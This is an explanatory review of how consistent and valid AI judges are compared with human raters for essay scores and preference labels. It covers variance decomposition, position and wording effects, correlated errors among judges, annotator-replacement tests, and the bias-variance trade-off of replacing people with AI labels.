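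In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe this mechanism and report signs of it in real judges. They tested each of 48 wordings with both response orders and repeated every call. Lowering a Qwen model's temperature from 1 to 0 cut the chance of disagreement between two identical calls from 35.4% to 0.6%, while the component due to wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. The rise was far smaller than in the invented case, presumably because most wordings favoured the same response on most items.

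That rise is easy to miss because, with only four calls per cell, chance alone makes equivalent wordings look different. A simple estimate that ignored this came to 0.055 at both temperatures. The same kind of subtraction that separates stable disagreement from noise in people corrects the problem. It also changes comparisons between judges. Qwen3.6 seemed to depend more on wording than Google's Gemma 3 before the correction, and less after it.

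Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always make repeated calls identical. In Sunkavalli's audit, it removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated calls, depending on the judge. It changed the judges' average scores by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, so the harsh judges still scored harshly.

### Order and wording

The clearest evidence of position bias comes from tasks with right answers. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), AI judges chose between correct and incorrect solutions to coding problems. Their accuracy changed by up to 14% depending on whether the correct solution came first or second, though stronger judges such as Gemini 2.5 Pro varied less. Differences of taste can't explain this, since swapping two pieces of code doesn't change whether either works.

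The largest source of inconsistency differs between judges. Feng and colleagues found that variation between identical calls made up 76% of all disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest source was response order. Averaging more calls in the same order would help with Qwen3.6 but do little for Gemma 3, which has to be run with the responses in both orders.

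Showing both orders also produces ties. A judge that always picks whichever response comes first will vote once for each, and the evaluator has to decide how to count the tie. Lowering the temperature made such ties more common for Qwen. The estimated effect of temperature on accuracy changed by almost 10 percentage points depending on whether Feng and colleagues treated ties as abstentions or settled them by coin toss.

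A judge's average consistency can hide large differences between pairs of responses. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, called two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, 50 times on each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of calls went against the judge's own majority choice. For the median pair, the figure was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for 28% of the pairs it was above 20%. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, so ordinary pairs would probably cause fewer reversals. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between calls, so some reversals may be due to position and not chance.

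The same study offers weaker evidence on two other points. GPT-4o mini mostly chose response A on 21 of the 29 pairs, which Yagubyan interprets as a bias toward the first position. But with the order shuffled, a judge that rated the A responses higher on quality might give the same result. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority choice in 25% of cases, but that is only about five of 20, and some of those pairs may have been near-ties that would have changed anyway.

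*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) tested wording more thoroughly. GPT-4o mini sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a person, a place or a number. Liu set the temperature to zero and wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning. Accuracy ranged from 54.6% with the worst prompt to 80.8% with the best. The labels varied less when the model rated the truth of political statements. A majority vote over ten prompts made the labels much more reproducible, at ten times the cost. Sorting questions is very different from judging tone, so wording may not have as large an effect on preference labels, but an evaluator can't measure that effect with only one prompt.

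### Essay marking

Sunkavalli's audit comes closest to the full crossed study. It was pre-registered, meaning that Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the scores. Besides the 977 Brazilian essays, it covered 1,400 English ones, for a total of 2,377. The scores on the Brazilian essays had these variance components:

| Source | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
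| Essay | 56.7% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge (severity) | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-essay | 14.3% |
| Judge-by-topic | 1.0% |
| Repeated calls | 7.8% |

A study of only one AI judge can overstate reliability. For a typical judge from the panel, it would report a coefficient of 0.91 for one call and 0.97 for three, ignoring severity, which cancels when one judge marks everything. As estimates of how AI judges in general would rank the essays, the same scores have coefficients of 0.72 and 0.77, and no number of repeated calls to that judge could raise the figure above 0.80. Three different judges called once each would reach 0.89.

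The AI judges differed in severity much more than the human markers did. On the English essays, the two trained people who marked each set differed on average by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair. The ranking of judges from harsh to lenient also depended partly on how Sunkavalli worded the rubric. A paraphrase in Portuguese hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.89), but an English paraphrase changed it much more (0.56).

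Repeated calls made the scores consistent but not accurate. Nine of the 12 judges reached a self-consistency of 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. On three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's scores differed more from the human marks than the two trained people's marks differed from each other.

Adjusting for severity helped only partly. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to estimate each judge's average offset on the Brazilian exam and subtracted it. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge had failed 56% of all the essays when the human reference would have passed them. The adjustment reduced this to 10%, but 16% of all the essays now passed when the human reference would have failed them. The remaining error came largely from the judge's disagreement with people about particular essays, which subtracting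 a constant cannot correct.

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao found a different pattern in the scoring of 120 short texts by learners of Chinese. In the overall scores, the seven AI raters differed less in severity than the two human raters did, but they disagreed more about which students had written better, the kind of disagreement that lowers a generalizability coefficient. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

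A panel of AI judges can vary more than a panel of people, even if each AI judge is consistent from call to call. This comparison used two experienced human examiners, and its AI judges included models as old as ChatGPT-3.5. The analysis also had no term for repeated calls, so the largest variance component for the AI judges combines lasting differences with noise.

Panels that mixed people and AI raters gave more reliable scores than purely AI ones. For example, one person and two AI raters were more reliable than three AI raters. On the email-writing tasks, though, adding a second AI rater to a panel of one person and one AI rater lowered reliability, because the AI share of the average rose from half to two-thirds.

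### From essays to preferences

Essay marking has an agreed rubric, and exam boards train people to apply it. When two raters disagree about an essay, an evaluator can usually treat the difference as error without asking whose values it reflects. This makes essays useful for detecting harsh judges, version shifts and inconsistency between calls. But the rubric already settles most of the questions that make preference labels difficult. If one AI judge consistently favours candour over comfort, an essay study can't show whether an evaluator should correct that preference or keep it.

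The sizes of the components won't carry over either. Severity, the largest judge effect in Sunkavalli's audit, doesn't change which of two responses a judge prefers, so it mostly disappears from preference labels. The judge-by-item component remains. The essays also varied widely in quality, whereas the two responses in a preference pair are often close. When the real differences between items are smaller, the same disagreement between judges gives a lower coefficient.

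Agreement between AI judges also depends heavily on what they are judging. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies, all run at a temperature of zero, score 1,946 transcripts of executives answering analysts' questions, using 13 measures. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences the models agreed on between transcripts, 33.4% from severity, and 32.2% from the models' separate reactions to particular transcripts. The differences they agreed on accounted for 74% of the variance in scores for how positive the executives sounded, but only 13% for integrity.

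A stricter rule didn't necessarily help. When Boustanifar and Mansouri told the models exactly which kinds of specific detail to count, the shared part was only 4%. Counting words in a long transcript may be hard for a model without tools, so this doesn't prove that clear rules fail in general, but it does show that a precise instruction isn't evidence of precise labels. Averaging all seven models' scores gave a coefficient of at least 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures for ranking the transcripts, but on only five for the actual level of the scores.

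### Why more items can make a benchmark less trustworthy

Developers often want an average, such as the share of a chatbot's responses that are safe, more than they want any single label. Messing adapts the D study to this case. For I items, J judges, W wordings and C calls, the main terms in the variance of the average are:

σ²(i)/I + σ²(r)/J + σ²(w)/W + σ²(ir)/(IJ) + σ²(rw)/(JW) + σ²(e)/(IJWC)

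Here r stands for the judge and w for the wording. Adding items shrinks every term with I in the denominator. The judge severity term is divided only by the number of judges, so with one judge it doesn't shrink, no matter how many items are added.

Messing estimated the variance components for 141 responses from four chatbots to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three AI judges rated the responses, using up to five wordings and eight repeated calls. Differences in the judges' severity made up 43.8% of the variance of the benchmark's average. Differences between items in the same hazard category made up 20.8%, item-by-judge disagreement 16.7%, and wording-by-judge effects 12.4%. Repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%.

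Those percentages describe the average over all 141 items, and they are very different for single labels. Averaging divides the item-by-judge component by 141 but does not change the severity component. In a single label, the item-by-judge component is more than 50 times as large as the severity component. Call-to-call noise, which is negligible in the average, is also large in a single label. Each judge's reactions to particular items therefore matter most to a developer who trains a reward model on individual labels, while the chosen judge's overall harshness or leniency matters more to one who publishes a safety score.

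With only three judges, the estimate of how much judges in general differ is rough. The judge-related terms had a total share of 73%, and leaving out each judge in turn gave totals between 68% and 83%, which suggests that no single judge was responsible for the high share. Messing treats the models as fixed, since evaluators choose them deliberately, but still includes their differences when calculating uncertainty. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.

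The D study then compared possible designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all five wordings and eight repeated calls would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and cut the error by only another 5%.

Ignoring differences between judges also makes confidence intervals misleading. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Messing tested this on 4,676 comparisons from LM Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), using the average over three AI judges and five wordings as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000, only 78% of them contained the true value. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval without bringing the judge's answer closer to that average. Intervals that allowed for differences between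 judges and wordings contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

That test used an AI average as the true value, so it did not measure accuracy. Messing separately compared the labels with the human votes. Averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with the human voter from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges gave graded scores, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they only chose a winner.

### Nine judges worth two

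Adding judges helps less than the D study predicts if the judges make the same mistakes. The survey-research formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk applied to tired raters also works for AI panels. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. When ρ is zero, nine judges are worth nine votes, and when it is 1 they are worth one.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another on 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of those people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about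 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of those items if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, a judge that sides with the 45 isn't clearly wrong. But shared minority readings don't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also ran the judges on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is designated as better, and there the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

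Different wordings and a higher temperature left the figure almost unchanged, and having the judges reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60). For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That estimate is rough because it draws labels at random from each item's pool instead of following the same ten people from item to item.

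A panel of correlated judges can have the same problem as a single judge, because a crossed study assigns whatever the judges have in common to the item component. If every judge overrates long answers, the study will count the effect of length as a real difference between responses, and the coefficient will go up. In the earlier example, a study with ten judges would show that 0.90 of the stable 1.50 was common to AI judges, but part of that 0.90 could still be a preference that AI models share with each other and not with people. Detecting this requires labels from outside the panel, either from items with known answers or from people who have labelled the same pairs.

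With such labels, even weak or repetitive judges can be useful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared keeping every judge with keeping only the five most accurate for estimating the probability that a response was the better one. Li used half of each benchmark's correct labels to learn how far to trust the votes. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, keeping all 174 judges gave a log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) of 0.006, against 0.013 for the top five. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, provided the evaluator knows to reverse its votes. Disagreement from weaker judges also shows which items the panel should be less confident about. When the votes were not calibrated, dropping weak judges sometimes gave better results. Li's benchmarks all have a designated correct response, so using the method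 on questions of taste would first require calibration labels from the people whose preferences matter.

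## Testing whether noise or value differences disappeared

In the invented human study, the labels that different people give the same pair in one session have a variance of 1.45. Repeated calls to the AI judge in the running example have a variance of 0.10, so replacing the people with the judge reduces the variance of labels on a typical pair by 1.35. Of that reduction, 0.65 comes from removing lasting differences between people, which can't exist with only one judge, and 0.70 comes from lower noise. An evaluator with only one label per person couldn't work out this split, since noise alone could produce the same reduction.

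Agreement with the majority is just as ambiguous. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time and with the annotators' majority vote 68.6% of the time. GPT-4 might have found a preference that people share but sometimes mislabel. But in either of the two towns that vote 60/40, a judge that always picked the blunt response would agree with 60% of individual labels and with about 65% of the majority votes among three randomly chosen people. That judge would overrule 40 people with firm views in the first town but nobody in the second, where everyone leans slightly toward the blunt response.

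### Three tests

To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator needs repeated labels from people and more than a single choice from the AI.

| Test | Result if only noise has gone | Result if lasting differences have gone too |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus test: compare the judge with the human consensus and with subgroup averages, corrected for unreliability | Correlation near 1 with the consensus and with every subgroup | Correlation well below 1 with at least one subgroup |
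| Probability test: compare the judge's stated probabilities on pairs with lasting splits and on pairs where individuals waver | Close to the real split on the first kind, decisive on the second | Equally decisive, or equally hesitant, on both kinds |
| Panel test: compare the disagreements among several AI judges with those among people | The judges form the same camps as people | The judges agree with one another, or divide along lines of their own |

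For the probability test, the evaluator uses repeat labels to find pairs on which people disagree but each give consistent answers, and pairs on which individuals keep changing their answers. The judge estimates what share of people prefer each response on reflection. In the first 60/40 town, the right answer for the blunt response is 60%. In the second it is close to 100%, because everyone has the same slight preference. A judge that answers 95% for both towns misses the minority in the first, and one that answers 60% for both mistakes hesitation in the second for disagreement. The question also needs a "no preference" option. It is safest to sort the pairs using labels from half of the people and measure the splits using labels from the other half. Otherwise some pairs will look divided only because several people happened to make mistakes.

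People who choose candour over comfort on one pair of responses tend to choose it on other pairs too. In the panel test, the evaluator should check whether AI judges show the same consistency. It isn't enough for the judges to disagree about the same pairs as people, because two nearly equal responses or a badly worded prompt can divide any group of raters. A panel drawn from several companies may be too uniform for this test, because AI judges share many of their errors. Giving the judges different personas adds variety, but whoever writes the personas decides which camps can appear.

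### How much of the judge's view people share

The consensus test starts with the covariance between the judge's labels and the average human label across pairs. Random errors in people's labels are unrelated to those in the judge's, so neither changes the covariance on average. But each inflates the variance of its own set of labels, which makes the raw correlation too low.

Suppose the covariance is 0.90. The human consensus has a variance of 1.00 across pairs, and the judge's settled view has a variance of 1.50. The part of the judge's variance that the consensus predicts is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the consensus:

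0.90² / 1.00 = 0.81

The remaining 1.50 − 0.81 = 0.69 is the judge's own pattern. In the earlier example, 0.60 of the 1.50 was specific to this judge and 0.90 was common to AI judges. If the specific part is unrelated to what people think, then 0.69 − 0.60 = 0.09 is a pattern that AI judges share with one another but not with people.

The corrected correlation between the judge and the consensus is 0.90/√(1.00 × 1.50) = 0.73. Without the correction, one call to the judge would correlate 0.46 with one person's labels and 0.58 with the average of three people's labels. Cui and colleagues found a similar rise, but here it occurs even though the judge has a large pattern of its own. The rise mainly shows that the average of three people's labels is more reliable than one person's label.

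A typical person's settled view also departs from the consensus, with a variance of 0.60, so the judge, at 0.69, is about as idiosyncratic as one person. Averaging over 100 people reduces their variance to 0.006 because their individual departures largely cancel, but averaging over 100 calls to the judge leaves its 0.69 unchanged because every call shares the same departure.

Some of that pattern may be one group's side of a dispute. Suppose half the population favours candour and the other half favours comfort. The two camps' averages depart from the consensus in opposite directions, with a variance of 0.20 across pairs, and these departures are unrelated to the consensus. If the judge sides completely with the candour camp, its corrected correlation is 0.82 with that camp and 0.52 with the other. The candour camp's position then accounts for 0.20 of the judge's 0.69, and the remaining 0.49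 matches neither camp.

The correction matters most for small groups. With the variances in the running example, if a judge were equally close to two groups, its settled view would correlate 0.70 with the average of 30 people from one group but only 0.60 with the average of three people from the other. An evaluator could easily mistake that gap for bias against the smaller group.

Even a corrected correlation of 1 with the whole population wouldn't show that only noise had disappeared. If the judge's correlations with the two camps were lower, it would have averaged their views and lost the disagreement between them. The shared 0.81 may also partly reflect common mistakes, because the covariance increases if people and the judge both overrate confident answers that are wrong.

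### Demographic groups and divided ratings

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared AI labels with labels from individual people in different groups. Three models, each with three prompts, rated the toxicity, offensiveness or politeness of comments and emails. The researchers tested whether an annotator's gender, race or education predicted agreement with the AI. The differences were small, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55, and they changed direction between datasets. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets.

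Label entropy, which measures how evenly people's labels are spread over the available options, was by far the strongest predictor. The more people disagreed with one another, the less often the AI agreed with any one of them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by construction. If a comment splits people evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", an AI judge can agree with only half of them, whichever label it picks. This is true whether those people hold firm views or are guessing, so the entropy result can't separate noise from value differences.

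The demographic result is more informative because it counts against the idea that these models consistently agree more with white people, men or graduates. But the study compared the AI with individuals and did not correct for how reliable each group's labels were. A group that labelled less carefully would appear further from the AI even if its settled views were the same. Each demographic variable also had only two categories.

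In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about preferences. They collected 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 preferences between two responses, using 50 open-ended prompts and 25 people to judge each item. They then compared the average human judgment with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The scores tracked the human averages less well when the responses were similar in quality and when people disagreed most about them.

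Both results are consistent with AI judges handling divided opinion badly, but selecting items that divide raters can lower a correlation by itself. In the running example, suppose an evaluator keeps only a set of pairs for which the variance of the human consensus is a quarter of what it was. The corrected correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.48, although the judge's behavior hasn't changed. Something similar can happen with divided items, because widely scattered ratings tend to average out near the middle of the scale. Those averages are also less reliable. Correcting for both effects would show how much of the drop Jiang and colleagues found is due to the judges themselves.

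The paper is better known for its findings about the text that language models write, and those findings have since been strongly criticized. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) contest three claims.

One claim is that many models' metaphors for time form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Among 2,150 of the original responses, 90.2% used a river, only 3.3% used weaving, and many other images appeared in small numbers.

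Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline for similarity. Jiang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which have almost nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of responses that expressed different ideas about the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of those pairs passed the original threshold for high similarity. Pairs of model responses passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

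The last disputed claim is that restoring variety requires developers to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt increased the measured variety, but it is unclear whether it also increased the number of distinct ideas.

The doubts about the comparison between AI scores and human ratings come from how the researchers selected the items. None of these objections concerns that comparison, so the critique leaves those doubts unchanged.

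### Whether AI judges can predict a split

In one of the two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, the AI judge picked a winner about as often on pairs that divided raters as on pairs they agreed on, an early sign that AI judges miss lasting disagreement. But a judge told to pick the better response may do so even if it could predict that people would disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) instead had models estimate the proportion of people who would choose each label, using datasets on hate speech and emotion and the preference dataset HelpSteer2.

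To estimate how people split on an item, the researchers either asked the model for a percentage or called it ten times and counted its answers. On the most divided items, the stated percentage was closer to the real split in 98.3% of comparisons between otherwise identical set-ups. Repeated calls mostly show how uncertain a model is about its own answer, which needn't resemble how people divide.

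Ni and colleagues then compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built from the same base models. The reasoning models had been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On items where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the annotators' real split in 18% of comparisons. On a random sample of items, most of which were less divided, they came closer in 62%. One plausible explanation is that training on problems with a single right answer teaches a model to settle on one answer.

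Reasoning itself wasn't the problem, since ordinary chat models did better on items that divided human raters in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned step by step. But showing a model five items with their human labels made its estimates of how raters split worse in every comparison on HelpSteer2.

The study used reasoning models from the early-2025 DeepSeek-R1 series, so the result may not hold for current ones. It also couldn't separate lasting disagreement between raters from individual inconsistency, because no rater labeled the same item twice. Ni and colleagues required at least two dissenters on each divided item to reduce the influence of carelessness. But if five people share a preference and each mistakenly picks the other label 15% of the time, they will still split three to two on about 16% of items. A model that predicted near-unanimity on those items would fail to match the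 recorded labels even though it was right about what people think.

### Where panels of AI judges disagree

The best evidence for the panel test comes from political science. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no classification task, such as whether a text discussed gun control, from each of 14 published studies. The three researchers and 13 language models independently coded 100 texts per study from the same written instructions. All but the oldest model agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with one another.

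The models also disagreed mostly about the texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement with Gini impurity, the chance that two labels drawn at random, with replacement, will differ. For example, a panel of 13 has an impurity of about 0.25 when two members dissent. In the seven studies with more reliable human labels, the models' impurity averaged 0.075 when all three people agreed and 0.250 when they didn't. In the other seven, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239.

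The models therefore still mostly agreed on the texts that divided people. A two-to-one split among three people has an impurity of 0.44. Comparing the models with that figure exaggerates the difference, because the researchers deliberately chose texts on which people had split, and some of those splits were probably mistakes.

Much of the original disagreement in one study came from unclear instructions. Nakamura and colleagues wrote a clearer codebook (the coding instructions) for that study, and the people and models classified the texts again. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the people, while two small older models got worse.

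The study supports only the weaker part of the panel test. It found that people and models had difficulty with the same texts, but it did not test whether the models split into the same camps as people. Deciding whether a speech mentions fiscal policy also depends less on taste than choosing between candour and comfort.

### Mistakes under very detailed rules

AI judges can also remove human mistakes that would persist in a retest. Berlin and Swanda, at Cisco, write long definitions of harmful content for AI judges to apply. The harassment definition has more than 300 lines, including decision rules and worked examples. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compares how often three people failed to agree on whether a user intended harm with how often three AI models did, using the same definitions.

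| Category | Three people: split decisions per 1,000 | Three AI models: split decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The test used 392 conversations, so the gap for harassment amounts to only two or three of them. The gap for non-violent crime is much too large to dismiss as a few conversations.

Berlin and Swanda then examined all 91 cases in which the human majority and the AI majority disagreed about intent. They found that human annotators made two systematic mistakes. Some filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without judging whether it also counted as non-violent crime. Others reacted to alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the written rule.

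A mistake that a rater repeats looks like stable disagreement, so neither a fall in the stable component nor a fall in total variance proves that value differences have disappeared. In this case, the AI models seem to have removed errors that people would probably have made again the next month.

The comparison favours the models, however, because Berlin and Swanda refine their definitions by finding conversations on which models from different companies disagree and rewriting the rules until the models converge. People had no comparable part in removing the ambiguities that confused them. The definitions also settle many questions of value in advance, such as when criticism of a public figure becomes harassment, so, as with any prescriptive labelling, the labels can't show how many people would have drawn the line elsewhere.

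### Tests that reward siding with the majority

Developers increasingly use a formal test to justify replacing people with an AI judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed one that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the AI match the remaining annotators on each item. The AI wins against an annotator if it matches the others significantly better than that person does, after an allowance for the AI's lower cost. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

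Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under this test gives each item the majority label or, when the labels are numbers, the mean. This ideal makes sense if the annotators are all trying to report the same thing and sometimes fail.

Suppose three of five annotators always choose candour over comfort, the other two always choose comfort, and the AI always chooses candour. When the test leaves out someone who favours comfort, that person matches one of the remaining four and the AI matches three. When it leaves out someone who favours candour, that person and the AI each match two, and the cost allowance turns the tie into a win for the AI. The AI beats all five annotators without expressing the view that two of them hold. It would also win if all five favoured candour and sometimes chose comfort by mistake, so a pass could mean that either noise or value differences disappeared.

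Of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tested, MT-Bench was the only one in which annotators compared two chatbot conversations. None of the six models passed the test on MT-Bench. Calderon and colleagues also suggest a modified test that takes minority opinions into account in subjective tasks.

A newer test, *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), works when different people have labelled different items, which is common with preference data. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label and recalculates the agreement. The AI passes if researchers can be confident that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the AI passed in 35.3% of the combinations tested when using a standard prompt, and in 47.3% when each model used its best prompt.

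The test seems to work well when there are correct answers. On a set of photographs with known contents, eight of the nine AI set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Results for preferences are harder to interpret. On MultiPref, replacing one of three human labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. Gemini could have caused that rise by making fewer mistakes than the human raters or by consistently siding with the majority view.

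Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of people with different perspectives. An AI that followed the larger group passed the standard test at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. They say this test measures whether the AI preserves what annotators share, and they offer two variants for studies that also need to represent annotators' differences.

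One variant runs the test separately within each demographic group. On DICES-350, a set of conversations that people rated for safety, four models passed with all annotators pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. These failures are useful evidence of a problem that pooling can hide, but a model can also fail because a group supplied too little data for a confident result. Within each group, the test still favours that group's majority.

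The other variant fails an AI judge that raises agreement too much as well as one that lowers it too much. It would reject a judge that erased a real dispute, but also one that removed only people's slips, because fewer slips raise agreement too. The variant can therefore protect variation, but it can't distinguish real disagreement from noise.

### The trouble with a single gold label

Many evaluators skip replacement tests and choose the judge that most often matches a gold label, usually the majority's choice. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items with more than one reasonable rating, which they call indeterminacy. A rater who must pick a single rating for such an item can't record that another seemed equally reasonable.

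Suppose 30% of people find only the blunt response acceptable, 30% find only the gentle one acceptable, and 40% would accept either. If three-quarters of that last group pick the gentle response when forced to choose, it gets 60% of the labels and becomes the gold label, even though each response is acceptable to 70% of people. A judge that picks the gentle response when both are acceptable will then score better than one that picks the blunt response, even if it is worse at recognizing what people would accept.

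Guerdan and colleagues write the observed distribution of choices as

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* gives the shares of people who would consistently accept each set of options if they rated carefully. E describes how lapses of attention change those sets, and F describes how people pick one option from a set. Forced choices reveal only O. Many combinations of real disagreement, lapses and tie-breaking habits can produce the same O, so the majority label can't show which one did.

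In one experiment, five commercial models rated comments for toxicity. The model that the usual validation methods selected as the judge performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed a comment to have several reasonable ratings.

The proposed remedy is to let raters mark every option they consider reasonable, or at least to offer a "maybe", and to compare the judge with the resulting distribution of human ratings. This removes forced tie-breaks but not persistent misunderstandings. The model also assumes that lapses and tie-breaking habits are the same for all raters. If one group is more careless, the method may count some of that carelessness as a difference of opinion.

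### The missing crossed study

None of these studies had the same people and the same AI judges label the same preference pairs on several occasions. Jiang and colleagues had judgments from many people and many AI scores for the same pairs, but each person judged a pair only once. The ten people in the three-day retest repeated their choices, but each person judged different pairs from the others, and no AI judge took part. Sunkavalli's 12 judges marked everything three times, but they marked essays, not preference pairs.

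The existing evidence therefore can't show how much of the fall in variance came from noise and how much from lasting differences. It does support the narrower conclusions that AI judges can avoid some systematic human mistakes, that they have difficulty with many of the same items as people, and that some of them predict divided opinion poorly. A developer who reports only that AI labels vary less can't conclude that the missing variance was noise.

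A feasible study could test whether noise or value differences disappeared. Twenty people could each label 200 pairs twice, with a "no preference" option, producing 8,000 human labels. Ten AI judges could each label the same pairs using two wordings and both response orders, with two calls for each combination. They could also estimate how people would divide on each pair. The judges' preference labels would take 16,000 calls and cost about $70 at the average price per call in Sunkavalli's audit.

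The consensus test compares the judge with people across pairs, so its precision depends on the number of pairs. With 50 pairs, a corrected correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.84, even before allowing for uncertainty in the correction. With 200 pairs, the interval would narrow to about 0.66 to 0.79. Comparing subgroups would take about 20 people in each. To find out why some people disagreed consistently, the evaluator would also have to interview some of them.

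## What lower variance gains and what it costs

Until someone runs that study, an evaluator can still work out when a consistent judge is worth using. Averaging cancels most of the scatter in people's labels, but it doesn't remove a single judge's systematic tendencies.

### Splitting the error into three parts

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula for this trade-off. Suppose each label equals the target plus a bias μ, which all labels from the same source share, plus a random part with variance V. The random parts of any two labels have a correlation of γ. Averaging k labels leaves the bias unchanged. The variance of the averaged random part is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

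(kV + k(k − 1)γV)/k² = γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the average:

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Collecting more labels shrinks only the last term. The middle term sets a floor because it comes from errors the labels share, such as mistakes made on an evening when the whole team was tired.

In the running example, the target is the human consensus, and constant leans cancel because the same raters label every pair. The consensus has a variance of 1.00, the AI judge's settled view has a variance of 1.50, and their covariance is 0.90. The judge's squared bias, averaged over pairs, is the average squared gap between its settled view and the consensus, which is 1.50 + 1.00 − 2 × 0.90 = 0.70. One call adds 0.10 of noise, so the total error is 0.80.

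A random sample of people gives an unbiased estimate of people's consensus. One person's label has an error of 1.40, made up of 0.60 from stable disagreement, 0.75 from the residual and 0.05 from changes that affect everyone in the session. Only the 0.05 remains when many people label in the same session.

| Labels for each pair | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One person | 1.40 |
| One call to the AI judge | 0.80 |
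| Two people | 0.73 |
| Unlimited calls to the same AI judge | 0.70 |
| Three people | 0.50 |
| Ten people | 0.19 |

One AI label is as accurate as the average of about 1.8 people, and unlimited calls raise this only to about 2.1. Switching to the AI judge would therefore greatly improve accuracy for a developer who can afford one human label per pair, but reduce it for one who can afford three. Reducing the judge's noise further would achieve almost nothing. To match five people with a single call, its squared bias would have to fall from 0.70 to 0.22.

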